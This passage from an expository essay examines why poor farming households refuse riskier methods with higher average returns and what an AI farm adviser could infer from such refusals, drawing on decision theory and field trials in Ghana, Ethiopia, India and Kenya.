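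The survival threshold works the same way. If falling below it is worse for a household than losing 195 units of grain, the household should refuse the new method. The method then also does more harm than good across all million households, even as judged by a risk-neutral developer.

### When pooling works

Sharing between lucky and unlucky households can change which method is better. If bad years are independent across households, 800,000 households have a good harvest in a typical year. If each gave up 10 of its 180 units, that would cover the shortfall and leave nobody with less than 100. The lucky households would keep 170 units, far more than the 120 they would have had with the old method. Even a household with γ = 3 should then adopt the new method, because its certainty equivalent would rise from 112 units to about 145. Without sharing, no household receives the average of 156 units,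 because each has either 180 or 60.

Economists have long made a similar argument about governments. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved in 1970 that, under certain conditions, a government can ignore risk when evaluating a public project, because a loss split among millions of taxpayers costs each of them almost nothing. In a passage quoted in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, they stress that the result depends on spreading each project's risk over many people, not on having many projects.

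In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees say they think the conditions the proof requires rarely hold. The government has to collect all of a project's gains and pay all its costs, the returns have to be independent of people's other income, and each person's share has to be tiny. But returns on infrastructure, for example, tend to rise and fall with national income, and some costs inevitably fall on small groups.

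An AI adviser on its own doesn't meet any of these conditions. The developer doesn't collect grain from users with good harvests or deliver it to users with bad ones. A household that has a bad year bears the whole loss, and if the cause is drought, there may also be less paid work on other farms. A cooperative, an insurer or a lender that cancels debts after a bad season could pool these losses, and the insurance trials in the next section test how farmers respond to such offers.

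The conditions matter much less for minor decisions, such as which of two cheap sprays to use on a patch of beans. A bad result does little harm, and the household makes so many of these choices that its own gains soon cover its losses. Thoma notes that risk neutrality may be right even from the user's own point of view when the user faces a risk very often. A farm adviser could therefore be risk neutral about sprays and still follow the household's own risk attitude on loans.

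### The same gamble year after year

A household that plants every year might seem able to pool its own risks over time. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering colleagues at lunch a coin flip that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such flips. He reasoned that he would almost certainly come out ahead, and the chance of losing money over a hundred flips is only about 1 in 2,300.

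Samuelson proved that somebody who maximises expected utility can't consistently refuse one flip and accept 100 if he would refuse the single flip at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Suppose he has played 99 times and has one flip left. By assumption he would refuse it, whatever he has won or lost so far, so he is better off with 99 flips than with 100. The same reasoning applies to the 99th flip, and so on back to the first. Samuelson thought his colleague's mistake was to look only at the probability of winning and ignore the possible loss, which had risen from $100 to $10,000.

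He also thought people misunderstand how insurance works. An insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, but dividing the risk among more owners makes each of them safer. By the same reasoning, the colleague should have asked for a hundred flips, each at a hundredth of the stakes.

A developer that averages over a million households makes much the same mistake, because it adds up a million risks without dividing any of them. The household can follow Samuelson's advice by trying the new method on part of its land. If the loan and the harvest shrink in proportion, it can use the method on up to a ninth of its land and still have 100 units in a bad year. Its average harvest would rise only from 117 to about 121 units, but it would no longer risk hunger.

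Later writers have defended the colleague. Samuelson's proof assumes that winning never makes a person more willing to bet, and he conceded in a footnote that a long series could be acceptable if single flips became attractive at higher incomes. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) shows that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common. Buchak's theory can also account for the colleague's answers. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) considers a cautious person who values each dollar equally but squares the chance of doing better when weighing a bet. She would refuse one of Samuelson's flips but accept any series of three or more.

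Thoma uses this result to question whether such caution makes sense at all. Everyone faces a long series of risky choices, so a cautious person who planned her whole life and stuck to the plan would accept nearly every small gamble that is favorable on average, much as someone without her caution would.

That is a good argument against being timid about small things, but it can require a very long series of choices. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022), compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. Someone with a quite mild γ of 0.5 would have to face this choice more than 2,540 times before always gambling became better. Wilkinson also shows that risk-averse people would still choose cautiously when one choice has much higher stakes than those that follow, or when few choices remain. A farmer has perhaps forty harvests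 in a lifetime, and a loan that could leave the family without its ox is among the biggest risks the farmer will ever take.

Averages are even more misleading when a single loss can ruin someone, as losing the ox might. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, a philosophy blog post, gives the example of a coin flip that either triples your stake or loses it all. If 1,024 players bet everything they have on each of ten flips, we should expect one to win every time and the other 1,023 to end with nothing. That one player's winnings bring the group's average to about 58 times the starting stake.

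The physicist Ole Peters, in *Time for a Change* (2012), argues that what matters to people is what happens over the course of their own lives, and recommends judging investments by their growth rate over time. The distinction is useful, but the recommendation doesn't protect the example household. If its harvests compounded like an investment, maximising long-run growth would be the same as having γ = 1. The new method's certainty equivalent would then be about 145 units, against 117 for the old, so the adviser would still tell the household to take the loan. Growth rates don't account for a threshold below which people go hungry.

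The danger of the new method over ten years depends mostly on storage. The table is for a household that eats 100 units a year and saves whatever it can.

| Household's position | Chance of falling short at least once in ten years |
|---|---|
| Surplus grain rots, so nothing can be saved | 89% |
| Grain keeps, but the store is empty at the start | 21% |
| Grain keeps, with 40 units stored at the start | 4% |
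| Grain keeps, with 80 units stored at the start | 1% |

The 89 per cent is the chance of at least one bad year in ten, or 1 − 0.8¹⁰. If grain can be stored, a household that starts with nothing faces nearly all its risk in the first year. If that year is good, its risk over the next ten years is about 1 per cent.

The best advice for a household whose grain keeps may be to wait. Two good years with the old method would leave it with 40 units in store and cut its risk from 21 per cent to 4 per cent. An adviser that considers only this season's average, or only the average over a lifetime, would miss this reason to wait.

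### One model advising a whole region

Thoma's calculations assume that the outcome of each choice is independent of the others. But farmers in one district have the same weather, and those who use the same app may also be following the same advice.

Even moderate correlation between users' outcomes removes most of the benefit of averaging over many users. If the correlation between any two households' harvests were 0.25, the average harvest of a million households would vary as much as the average of four independent ones. A developer with users in both Ethiopia and Brazil has steadier totals, because a drought rarely hits both countries at once. But an Ethiopian family gains nothing from a good year in Brazil unless somebody sends it grain or money.

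Shared advice also weakens the help that neighbours can give each other. In a drought, a household that kept the old method has 5 units of grain to spare, while one that adopted the new method needs 40, so it takes eight households on the old method to support one on the new. If more than a ninth of the district switches, there won't be enough spare grain for everyone who needs it, and if everybody switches there will be none. Families may also have to sell their oxen at the same time, when few people nearby can afford to buy one.

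A mistake by the model would spread in the same way. For a household with γ = 2, the new method is better only if fewer than 28 per cent of years are bad. Suppose the model assumes 20 per cent everywhere, but the true figure in one dry district is 30 per cent. The model would wrongly recommend the new method to every such household there in the same season. Human advisers make mistakes like this too, but a district with several advisers would probably hear more than one opinion.

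The developer could limit the damage by recommending the new method to only some households, but this would be hard to justify to the others. A household with γ = 2 that would be better off switching would have to give up an average of 39 units a year for its neighbours' benefit, perhaps without knowing it. Telling each household how many others nearby are switching would be more honest. Their switching changes the household's own risk, since a family counting on its relatives' grain in a bad year may need a store of its own.

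Some problems do need a common rule. Thoma mentions self-driving cars, which might coordinate their driving to prevent traffic jams, benefiting every passenger. Farmers might similarly accept a limit on how many households in a district can take the loan in one season, if a drought could otherwise leave nobody with grain to lend. For all million households to switch at once, somebody would need 40 million units of grain, or the money to buy them, before the first planting, because the first year could be the bad one.

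## Why poor households turn down options with higher average returns

Many real farmers face a choice like the example household's and keep the old method. In experiments on farmers' own plots in northern Ghana, spending an extra $60 an acre on fertiliser, including the labour to apply it, produced about $215 of extra output. Yet the median farmer there used no fertiliser or other farm chemicals, as Karlan, Osei and colleagues report in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints* (2014).

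A household that couldn't survive a bad year may be right to refuse an option with a higher average return, even if it is no more cautious by nature than a richer neighbour who accepts. An adviser with only these figures might miss this and decide that the farmers were badly informed, or so timid that it ought to overrule them. Economists have looked for evidence that such refusals depend on what a household can afford to lose. They have compared households that have more and less to fall back on, and run trials that protect some households from the loss to see whether they change their minds.

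### Households with less to fall back on

In Ethiopia in the 1990s, fertiliser was a gamble much like the new method, because most buyers got it on credit and lenders enforced repayment strictly. *Consumption risk, technology adoption and poverty traps* (Dercon and Christiaensen, 2007) draws on four surveys of 1,477 households in 15 rural communities between 1994 and 1999. In each survey, 37 to 47 per cent of households were using fertiliser, but only 22 per cent were using it in all four.

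To find out whether fear of a hungry year was holding the others back, Dercon and Christiaensen estimated how much each household would consume if the rains were poor. They found that a 10 per cent drop in rainfall cut consumption by 2 per cent in a household with a typical amount of livestock, and by 1.5 per cent in one with 2.7 times as much. They then combined these estimates with about 20 years of local rainfall records to predict each household's consumption in the sort of dry year that comes about one year in five.

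Households used more fertiliser when their predicted consumption in a dry year was higher. This result comes from comparing each household with itself over time, after allowing for village-wide factors such as prices. A lifelong dislike of risk can't explain why the same family bought fertiliser in one year and not another. A shortage of cash doesn't seem to explain it either, because the livestock a household owned shortly before deciding had no clear separate effect.

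The effect is fairly small, though. On these estimates, doubling a household's predicted consumption in a dry year would raise its odds of using fertiliser by only about 18 per cent, and that figure depends on the 417 households that started or stopped during the study. Some other improvement in a household's fortunes could have raised both its predicted consumption in a dry year and its use of fertiliser. Dercon and Christiaensen partly tested for this by controlling for each household's consumption in the previous survey, and predicted consumption was still linked to the amount of fertiliser used.

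A bigger problem is that fertiliser may not have had the higher average return. The table gives estimates of what a hectare of cereals earned in birr, the Ethiopian currency, after paying for any fertiliser.

| Rainfall | Without fertiliser | With fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry (10th percentile) | 793 | 544 |
| Fairly dry (30th) | 1,423 | 1,388 |
| Typical (50th) | 1,601 | 1,740 |
| Fairly wet (70th) | 1,536 | 1,437 |
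| Very wet (90th) | 1,509 | 1,365 |
| Average of all nine levels, from 10th to 90th | 1,391 | 1,323 |

Fertiliser paid off when rainfall was close to normal and lost money otherwise, so the average return was about 5 per cent lower with it than without it. These figures use average prices for 1994–99. Prices were more favourable in 1994–95, but even then fertiliser paid off only in a middle range of rainfall. A risk-neutral adviser with this table would have told the farmers not to buy it, so fear may not be needed to explain some of the refusals.

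The cost of playing safe is clearer in India. *Wealth, Weather Risk and the Composition and Profitability of Agricultural Investments* (Rosenzweig and Binswanger, 1989) covers farmers in six villages in semi-arid India. Investigators who lived in the villages recorded each household's property and transactions for seven to ten years, starting in 1975. Farm profits were very unstable, with a standard deviation that was on average 127 per cent of the mean, compared with 39 per cent for the earnings of young white men in the United States.

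The main danger was a late monsoon, and its arrival date was harder to predict in some villages than in others. Rosenzweig and Binswanger estimated how much each farmer's profits depended on that date, given the farmer's mix of land, animals, tools and other property. Where the date was less predictable, most farmers owned a safer mix that earned less on average. The researchers then estimated how much average profit fell when the arrival date became one standard deviation more variable.

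| Farmer's wealth | Fall in average profit |
|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 35% |
| Median | 15% |
| Mean (well above the median, because a few farmers were rich) | 4.5% |
| Richest fifth | None |

Differences in attitudes to risk don't seem to explain the gap between rich and poor farmers. Most of these farmers had also taken part in an experiment that measured their attitudes to risk using real gambles, and allowing for those attitudes left the gap much the same. The study's main weakness is that it covered only six villages, and places with an unpredictable monsoon may differ in other ways that affect profits. The difference between rich and poor is statistically significant, but the direct effect of a less predictable monsoon isn't.

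In *Impact of risk aversion on fertiliser use* (2018), Khor, Ufer and colleagues also measured risk attitudes and wealth separately. They surveyed 243 maize-growing households in Yen Chau, a district in one of Vietnam's poorest provinces. Farmers rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and played a lottery game for money. Among roughly the poorest third, each extra point of risk aversion went with 30 to 350 kilograms less fertiliser per hectare, depending on the household's wealth and the measure of risk aversion. The average farmer used about 1,100 kilograms. Among richer farmers, risk aversion had no clear effect.

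If that is right, two equally cautious farmers may behave differently because only one of them has something to fall back on. But every farmer in the sample used some fertiliser, so the study is about how much they used, not whether they used it. The farmers may have worried about being cheated as well as about the weather, since substandard fertiliser was common in Vietnam and contained on average only 70 to 80 per cent of what was stated on the label. When Khor and colleagues measured wealth by income instead of by housing and possessions, the effect was clear for only the poorest 9 per cent.

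Morduch (1999), in *Risk Production and Saving*, points out that earlier experiments found farmers in central India to be at least moderately risk averse, while statistical studies of the same farmers found that risk had little or no effect on what they produced. One possible reason is that the statistical studies combined rich and poor farmers. If risk strongly affects poor farmers' decisions but hardly affects those of rich farmers, averaging over both groups can make it look unimportant.

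### How one bad year can do lasting damage

Poor farmers who lose part of their harvest often can't get enough from insurance, savings, loans or neighbours to cover the loss. In the Ghanaian study, the median household had about $450 worth of livestock and no formal savings. Its grain store was worth about $430 just after the harvest and was empty before the next one. The harvest it could lose in a drought was worth about $950.

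Neighbours can lend to a family whose bullock has died, but a late monsoon hurts the lenders as well. Rosenzweig and Binswanger found that when a household's farm profits fell by 100 rupees, it spent about 7 rupees less on food. When they removed the part of profits due to the weather, the remaining ups and downs had almost no effect on food spending. Errors in the data probably exaggerate this contrast.

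Families who run out of other options sell what they own. In the Indian villages, draft animals made up 73 per cent of the sales and purchases of lasting farm assets. Farmers there owned far fewer draft animals than would have been most profitable. Rosenzweig and Binswanger suggest this is because the farmers had sold animals to buy food after bad seasons. A loan makes such sales more likely. Dercon and Christiaensen cite an Ethiopian survey in which 20 per cent of farmers had not fully repaid their fertiliser loans, mostly because the harvest had failed. The penalties included prison and having to sell livestock or food.

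Selling an animal gets a household through this year but reduces every later harvest. Suppose the example household sells its ox after a bad year with the new method and goes back to the old method on less land. It then gets 95 units in a good year and 80 in a bad one. Its average falls from 117 to 92 units, so it is short of food every year and can never save enough to replace the ox. After eight years it has lost 200 units, which is more than the 195 units of extra harm needed to justify refusing the new method.

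Families can also keep the ox and eat less. Dercon and Christiaensen describe simulations by Zimmerman and Carter in which poorer households often did this, while richer ones sold or used up assets to keep eating normally. In the simulations, households that started out richer moved into riskier and more profitable activities, and those that started out poorer stuck with safe ones. This is an example of a poverty trap, in which being poor keeps a household poor.

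This kind of trap can arise without any difference in attitude to risk. Suppose two neighbours both have a γ of 2 and would do anything to avoid falling below 100 units. One has 40 units stored and the other has none. The first can adopt the new method, while the second keeps the old one. The gap between them grows by an average of 39 units a year, and an outsider could easily conclude that the richer neighbour is more enterprising.

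How often people are really trapped is less certain. Dercon and Christiaensen's published study, *Consumption risk, technology adoption and poverty traps* (2011), concludes that the lack of insurance leaves some households stuck in safe, low-return farming. But it followed households for only five years, and many of them started or stopped using fertiliser in that time, which doesn't look like a permanent trap. The example household could also escape by saving grain for two good years, unless something such as rot, illness or relatives in need stopped it from saving.

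Avoiding risk can reduce a household's income even if it eventually escapes poverty. Farmers in Shinyanga, a dry district of Tanzania, grew more sweet potatoes than would have been most profitable because the crop was reliable. Dercon and Christiaensen cite an estimate that farmers with few other ways to cope with risk gave up as much as 20 per cent of their income by doing so.

### Trials that cover the loss

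Surveys can't settle whether fear of a bad year causes refusals, because households that face more danger differ in many other ways. Fafchamps (2010), in *Vulnerability, risk management and agricultural development*, thought there was little hard evidence that risk was the main obstacle to new farming technology. Farmers with almost no insurance take plenty of risks, he noted. He also cited a simulation by Walker and Ryan in which removing all the risk from Indian farmers' millet yields was worth only a small share of their income. (Millet survives drought well and those farmers had other sources of income, so this may understate the danger of a riskier crop.)

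A trial can get around the problem by changing the risk people face without changing the people. In 2009, Karlan and colleagues randomly divided 502 households of maize farmers in northern Ghana, all with no more than 15 acres, into four groups. One group received cash, about $420 per farmer. Another received free insurance, which paid out if the nearest rain gauge recorded too many dry or too many wet days. A third received both, and the fourth received neither. The next year they added more households and sold the insurance at randomly chosen prices.

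The design separates two explanations for low investment. If lack of money keeps farmers from investing, cash should make them invest more. Insurance should make them invest slightly less, because it provides no money at planting time, and people who expect money later tend to spend more on themselves now. If the danger of a bad season keeps farmers from investing, insurance should raise investment and cash should do little. The table shows the results over the first two years, with dollar amounts adjusted for local prices.

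| | Farmers with neither | Effect of cash | Effect of insurance | Effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending on the farm | $2,058 | +$2 | +$266 | +$338 |
| Land farmed (acres) | 5.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Fertiliser and other chemicals | $158 | +$56 | +$38 | +$104 |
| Value of harvest | $1,177 | +$65 | +$104 | +$234 |

Insurance raised total spending by 13 per cent. Cash hardly changed the total, although it led farmers to buy more fertiliser. The insured farmers must have found the extra resources themselves, so lack of money can't have been the only thing holding them back. Some insurance payments arrived mid-season and may have paid for later purchases, but insured farmers also prepared more land, and they decided how much to prepare before any payment could arrive.

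Insured farmers also took more risk. They planted a larger share of their land with maize, which needs reliable rain, and were less likely to have any work outside farming. Compared with uninsured farmers' harvests, theirs were worth an estimated $127 less at 600 millimetres of rain, the low end of the usual range, and $344 more at 900 millimetres, the high end. The new method offers the example household the same kind of trade-off.

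The trial is strong evidence that insurance changes farmers' behaviour, but it doesn't show that their earlier caution was costing them money. Insured farmers spent $266 more and harvested crops worth $104 more, and the $104 could be due to chance. The comparison is uncertain because much of the spending was the family's own labour, which Karlan and colleagues valued at local wages the family might not have been able to earn. Two seasons are also too few to judge investments that depend on the weather, and neither was a drought year. The clearest benefit of insurance was that fewer families missed meals because they couldn't afford food. Without insurance or cash, 23 per cent of families had missed meals for this reason, and insurance and cash each lowered that share by 8 percentage points.

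Changing the crop can also reduce risk. Emerick, de Janvry and colleagues (2016), in *Technological Innovations, Downside Risk, and the Modernization of Agriculture*, ran a trial in 128 villages in the Indian state of Odisha, where floods often destroy rice. They gave some farmers seed for rice that can survive long periods under water. Those farmers then cultivated more land, used more fertiliser and credit, and switched to a planting method that takes more labour. Fear of floods may have held them back before, but the new rice also has a higher average yield where floods are common, which makes fertiliser a better investment even for a risk-neutral farmer. Fairly priced insurance is a better test of whether risk holds farmers back, because it lowers the risk without changing how well the crop grows.

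The same reasoning can apply outside farming. In northern Bangladesh, families often go hungry in the months before the rice harvest. They could send someone to a city to work, but if that person finds no job, the family loses the fare. In *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014) offered randomly chosen households $8.50 if a member made the trip. The offer led 22 per cent of households to send someone, and consumption at home rose. One and three years later, with no further payment, households that had received the offer were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to send someone.

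One explanation is that the first trip was the riskiest, because afterwards a family knew whether its member could find work. But $8.50 is a small sum, and Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak found it hard to explain why families who could see the benefit didn't save up for the fare. Fear of ruin is probably only part of the reason families in Bangladesh didn't go. The trial there is mainly evidence that their refusal was easy to change, and the Ghanaian trial is better evidence about why people refuse.

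### Why protection can change a choice without changing an attitude

Fafchamps explains the theory using a farmer who can put money into a safe asset or into a risky investment such as fertiliser. If the farmer can't insure the investment, the best amount to invest satisfies this condition:

π′(A) = (1 + r) × E[V′] ÷ E[θ × V′]

Here A is the amount invested, and π′(A) is the extra output from investing one more unit in an average season. The safe asset pays r. θ is the luck of the season, which averages 1, and V′ is how much one more unit of income is worth to the farmer in that season. E is the average over good and bad seasons.

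For a risk-neutral farmer, V′ is the same in every season, so E[θ × V′] and E[V′] cancel out and the farmer invests until the last unit earns as much on average as the safe asset. For a risk-averse farmer, extra income is worth most in bad seasons, when the investment produces least. That makes E[θ × V′] smaller than E[V′], so the farmer requires a higher average return and invests less.

Protection lowers the average return the example household needs before it will invest. Suppose it has a γ of 2 and the investment, like the new method, produces three times as much in a good year as in a bad one. With harvests of 180 and 60 units and no protection, the household needs an average return about 1.6 times the one a risk-neutral farmer would accept. If it shares harvests with other households, as in the earlier example, it has 170 and 100 units, and the figure falls to about 1.2 even though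 its γ is still 2. Savings have a similar effect, which is why Fafchamps warns against treating willingness to take risks as purely a matter of taste.

In Fafchamps's model, a farmer who can insure completely at a fixed price should decide how much to invest based on that price alone, whatever their attitude to risk. A cautious farmer will buy more insurance than a bold one, but both should use the same amount of fertiliser.

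The household wouldn't need complete insurance. Suppose it could pay 11.25 units of grain every year for a policy that pays 56.25 units in bad years. This is a fair price, because one year in five is bad. With the new method and the policy, the household would have 168.75 units in a good year and 105 in a bad one, compared with 120 and 105 under the old method. As long as extra grain is of any use to the household, no attitude to risk could justify keeping the old method, so an adviser could recommend the new one without knowing how cautious the household is.

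Real policies are less reliable than this. The Ghanaian insurance paid out according to a rain gauge, which might record enough rain while a farmer's own crops died. The example household would then have paid the premium and received nothing, leaving it with fewer than 49 units instead of the 60 it would have had without insurance. A household terrified of hunger could therefore sensibly refuse the policy too. Farmers in Ghana seem to have understood the danger. Only 40 to 50 per cent bought the insurance at a fair price. They were more likely to buy after they or people they knew had received a payment, and less likely after being insured through a good year and receiving nothing.

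The trials therefore support the conclusion that farmers' caution depended on what a bad season would do to them. Karlan and colleagues chose the groups at random, so insured and uninsured farmers had similar attitudes on average, and the difference in what they did must have come from the offer of insurance. If farmers had used little fertiliser because they liked familiar methods or had no use for a bigger harvest, insurance against bad weather wouldn't have changed much.

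The farmers may still have disliked risk. Buchak's Bob, who wants a guarantee, would also accept a gamble if somebody covered his losses. A household with a γ of 3 and no particular threshold would likewise refuse the new method without insurance and accept it with insurance, even though its attitude to risk stayed the same. A response to insurance shows that the possible loss deterred the family, but not whether it did so because it would ruin them or because they dislike risk for its own sake.

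### What an adviser should infer from a refusal

When a poor household refuses the new method, an adviser should first consider that the household may be right. Its members know things the adviser may not, such as whether the lender takes people's oxen and whether their relatives have any grain left. They may also know that the new method does worse on their land than the official figures suggest, as fertiliser did in much of the Ethiopian data. If the adviser calculates that they should accept, its figures are at least as likely to be wrong as the family is.

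The refusal is also weak evidence of how the household would treat a different risk, so the adviser shouldn't record "very risk averse" in the user's profile and apply it to choices such as which cheap spray to try on the beans. The record would also go out of date quickly. After two good harvests, the same family might have enough in store to take the loan, but an adviser that still treated the family as very risk averse would keep recommending the old method.

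Software that learns from past choices could make this mistake on a large scale. An adviser trained on the decisions of thousands of uninsured farmers would learn that poor households choose safe, low-yielding methods, and might treat those choices as what they want. If good insurance then reached the district, the adviser would keep giving advice suited to uninsured farmers. Richer farmers would get more ambitious recommendations, which would widen the gap between them and their neighbours.

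Treating an acceptance as proof of boldness is more dangerous. A farmer who adopted the new method while a charity was covering any shortfall hasn't shown that he would accept it without that cover. When the charity leaves, the adviser should return to the original question without inferring anything from his earlier choice.

Once the adviser finds that the possible loss is the obstacle, it can look for ways to reduce that loss before trying to change the household's mind. It could suggest an insurance policy that pays out when the household's own harvest fails, or a loan that the lender cancels in a drought. If neither exists, the household can try the new method on a small part of its land, or wait until it has enough grain in store. If none of these is possible, the adviser should recommend the old method, despite its lower average return.

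## Telling fear of ruin from other reasons for refusing

A household may refuse the new method because it fears a bad year, or because it has poor soil, has no money at planting time or distrusts the local fertiliser dealer. The Ghanaian insurance trial shows that risk holds some farmers back, but it doesn't show why any particular household refuses. An adviser that assumes the reason is always risk will suggest insurance to people who need something else.

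### The case against the risk explanation

Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, argues that economists accepted the risk explanation without testing it properly. In the 1960s and 70s, new varieties of rice and wheat spread quickly in favourable areas, but many farmers used less fertiliser than experts recommended. Economists reasoned that poor farmers use too little fertiliser because they are especially risk averse and fertiliser makes their income riskier. Roumasset thinks this has become conventional wisdom, and lists the Ghanaian study among the works that accept it. That is a little unfair, because the study did test whether insurance changes what farmers do.

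In Roumasset's view, a proper test has to measure the risk that a particular method poses to particular farmers, then show that a model that includes fear of loss predicts their behaviour better than one without it.

He applied this test to 67 rice farmers in two Philippine provinces in 1971–72. For each farmer, he estimated the income below which the family would have to sell possessions to pay for necessities. The estimate took account of household expenses, urgent debts, savings, other earnings and the emergency loans the family could get. He also asked farmers how often they lost part of a crop and how much. From this he calculated two amounts of fertiliser for each farmer. One would maximise average profit, and the other was the amount a farmer would choose by first keeping the chance of falling below the threshold acceptably low and only then considering profit.

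The profit-only prediction explained 58 per cent of the variation in how much fertiliser farmers used, and the safety-first prediction explained 53 per cent. Adding fear of loss made the predictions slightly worse, so Roumasset rejects it as the explanation for these farmers' choices.

Fertiliser made harvests more variable but usually didn't make a disaster more likely. Farmers who needed more than 400 pesos a hectare were less likely to fall short if they used more fertiliser. For those who needed 200 to 400 pesos, the safest amount was typically slightly more than the most profitable amount. Fertiliser raised the risk of falling short only for farmers who needed less than 200 pesos, and for them the most profitable amount was already safe enough. When fear of loss gave farmers a reason to depart from the most profitable amount, it was usually a reason to use more fertiliser.

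This is good evidence against the claim that poor farmers generally skimp on fertiliser out of fear. It is weaker evidence that fear played no part, because the two predictions were often too close for the data to distinguish. Roumasset accepts that the safety-first model isn't significantly worse, and that other farmers and technologies could give a different result. The farmers in irrigated areas were also in no danger of going hungry.

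Roumasset borrows a more general argument from Walker and Ryan. If a new method pays much better and adds little risk, even cautious farmers will adopt it. If it fails so often that its average return is lower than the old method's, even a risk-neutral farmer will refuse it. Fear of ruin affects the decision only when the new method pays moderately better and is considerably riskier. The household in the example faces this kind of choice, but many real households don't.

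A much larger study suggests the same. In *Fertilizer use and risk*, Nauges, Bougherara and Koussoubé (2021) used data on 4,428 maize farmers in Burkina Faso to estimate how nitrogen fertiliser affects the average harvest and its variability. They then modelled how much nitrogen farmers would choose on 4,618 plots in the country's central zone, changing one factor at a time in the model.

| Change to the model | Plots where farmers would use no nitrogen |
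|---|---|
| No change | 70% |
| Farmers become risk neutral | 68% |
| Maize price rises by 20% | 48% |
| Nitrogen price falls by 20% | 45% |
| Nitrogen price falls by 40% | 16% |

Nauges and colleagues found that prices mattered far more than risk aversion. But their best-fitting model gave farmers a relative risk aversion (γ) of only 0.5, so there was little risk aversion to remove, and a risk-neutral model fitted almost as well. With that γ, the example household would value the new method at about 151 units and adopt it. Their model also has no survival threshold, so we can't learn much from it about fear of ruin.

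### When the new option is the safer one

Suppose the example household owes a moneylender 25 units of grain and will lose its land if it doesn't pay this year. It now needs 125 units instead of 100. The old method never produces that much, while the new one does four years out of five. If losing the land is the worst thing that could happen, the new method is safer, and a desperate household can rationally choose it, even though a bad year would leave the family only 60 units to eat instead of 105. An adviser that knew the family was poor and cautious, but not that it was in debt, would probably recommend the old method.

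Some new technologies are safer for almost everyone. Patrick Ward and Vartika Singh measured the risk attitudes of farmers in rural India in experiments with real payouts, and studied whether the farmers would choose a new drought-tolerant rice. *Adoption of New Agricultural Technologies*, a summary by CSISA, the South Asian farm research programme they worked for, reports that farmers who were more averse to risk and losses were more likely to choose the new seed. If a cautious farmer refused this rice, an adviser should suspect some reason other than the risk of drought.

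### The method may not pay on this farm

Trials at Kenyan research stations found that hybrid maize and fertiliser raised yields and profits by 40 to 100 per cent, yet many farmers didn't use them. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2009) argues that most of these farmers were choosing sensibly, because the benefits vary greatly from farm to farm. Suri used surveys of about 1,200 households between 1997 and 2004. About 90 per cent of the households had planted hybrid maize at some point, so ignorance was an unlikely explanation.

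Suri estimates that hybrid seed raised yields by 60 per cent on average, but the figure was very different for different groups. Farmers who planted it every year had fairly high returns. Those who switched in and out, about 30 per cent of households, gained almost nothing from it, so it hardly mattered to them which seed they used. The strangest group never planted hybrid seed, although Suri estimates it would have raised their yields by about 150 per cent. They tended to live far from seed and fertiliser sellers. The price of seed was the same all over Kenya, so sellers couldn't charge more in remote places and had little reason to go there. (Distance is a problem elsewhere too. Blair (2025), in *Analyzing the drivers of agricultural technology adoption among smallholder farmers in Uganda*, reports that only 43 per cent of the households in one sample had a local shop selling farm supplies.)

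The 150 per cent is the least reliable of these figures. Suzuki (2024), in *Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption*, tested Suri's method on simulated farmers whose true returns were known. When the two technologies had different costs, the method gave accurate estimates for farmers who switched between them but biased estimates for those who always or never used the new one. Suri also assumes that farmers are risk neutral, so her study shows that their choices can make sense without fear, but it doesn't show that the farmers were unafraid.

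A method can also make money at one dose and lose it at another. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2010) reports that in western Kenya, half a teaspoon of fertiliser per maize plant cost about $20 an acre and added $25 to the value of the harvest. A second half-teaspoon cost another $20 and added less than $12. The officially recommended package, hybrid seed with fertiliser at planting and again later, had low or even negative returns on farmers' own plots. A farmer who refused that package was probably right, but could still have gained from the smaller dose.

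Yield figures leave out some costs. Duflo and colleagues put the annual return on the half-teaspoon at 106 per cent before counting any extra labour, and at 52 to 85 per cent after. If the new method's extra weeding stopped someone in the example household from earning wages worth 40 units of grain, its 39-unit advantage would disappear. Tenancy can also erase the advantage. By Roumasset's formula, a tenant who keeps two-thirds of the harvest, buys all the fertiliser and borrows at 50 per cent a season effectively pays 2.25 times the market price for it. Someone who didn't know those terms might mistake the tenant's refusal for timidity.

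### No money, or money at the wrong time

When Duflo and colleagues asked farmers why they didn't use fertiliser, 79 per cent said they didn't have enough money. Fewer than 2 per cent said it was unprofitable, and few said it was too risky. The risk was small, because farmers could wait until the seeds had germinated before applying the fertiliser.

"No money" seems to mean that the household needs a loan, and sometimes it does. In the Ghanaian trial, cash grants did lead farmers to buy more fertiliser. But Kenyan shops sold fertiliser by the kilogram, so even a poor farmer could have started with a little and bought more from the proceeds. In Suri's surveys, 41 per cent of households tried to borrow in 2004, and 83 per cent of those succeeded. Households that never used hybrid seed had no more trouble getting credit than the others. (These figures may understate the problem, since people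 who expect a refusal don't apply.)

Duflo and colleagues suspected that many farmers had money after the harvest, put off buying fertiliser, and had spent the money by the time they needed the fertiliser. Among farmers who had taken part in an earlier demonstration, 98 per cent planned to use fertiliser the next season, but only 36 per cent did. To test the idea, the researchers let some randomly chosen farmers buy fertiliser at full price, with free delivery, just after the harvest. Other randomly chosen farmers got an offer two to four months later, when it was time to apply the fertiliser. About a quarter of farmers who got no offer used fertiliser.

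| Offer | Increase in the share of farmers using fertiliser |
|---|---|
| Free delivery, just after the harvest | 17 to 18 percentage points |
| Free delivery, later | 9 to 10 points (possibly due to chance) |
| Free delivery and half price, later | 13 to 14 points |

The early offer of free delivery worked at least as well as a half-price sale later on, although it saved only a half-hour trip, worth less than 5 per cent of the price. Before the harvest, the researchers asked another group of farmers when they would like the offer, and 44 per cent chose straight after the harvest. Many of them probably knew they would otherwise spend the money, because a farmer who was sure of keeping it would have no reason to pay so early.

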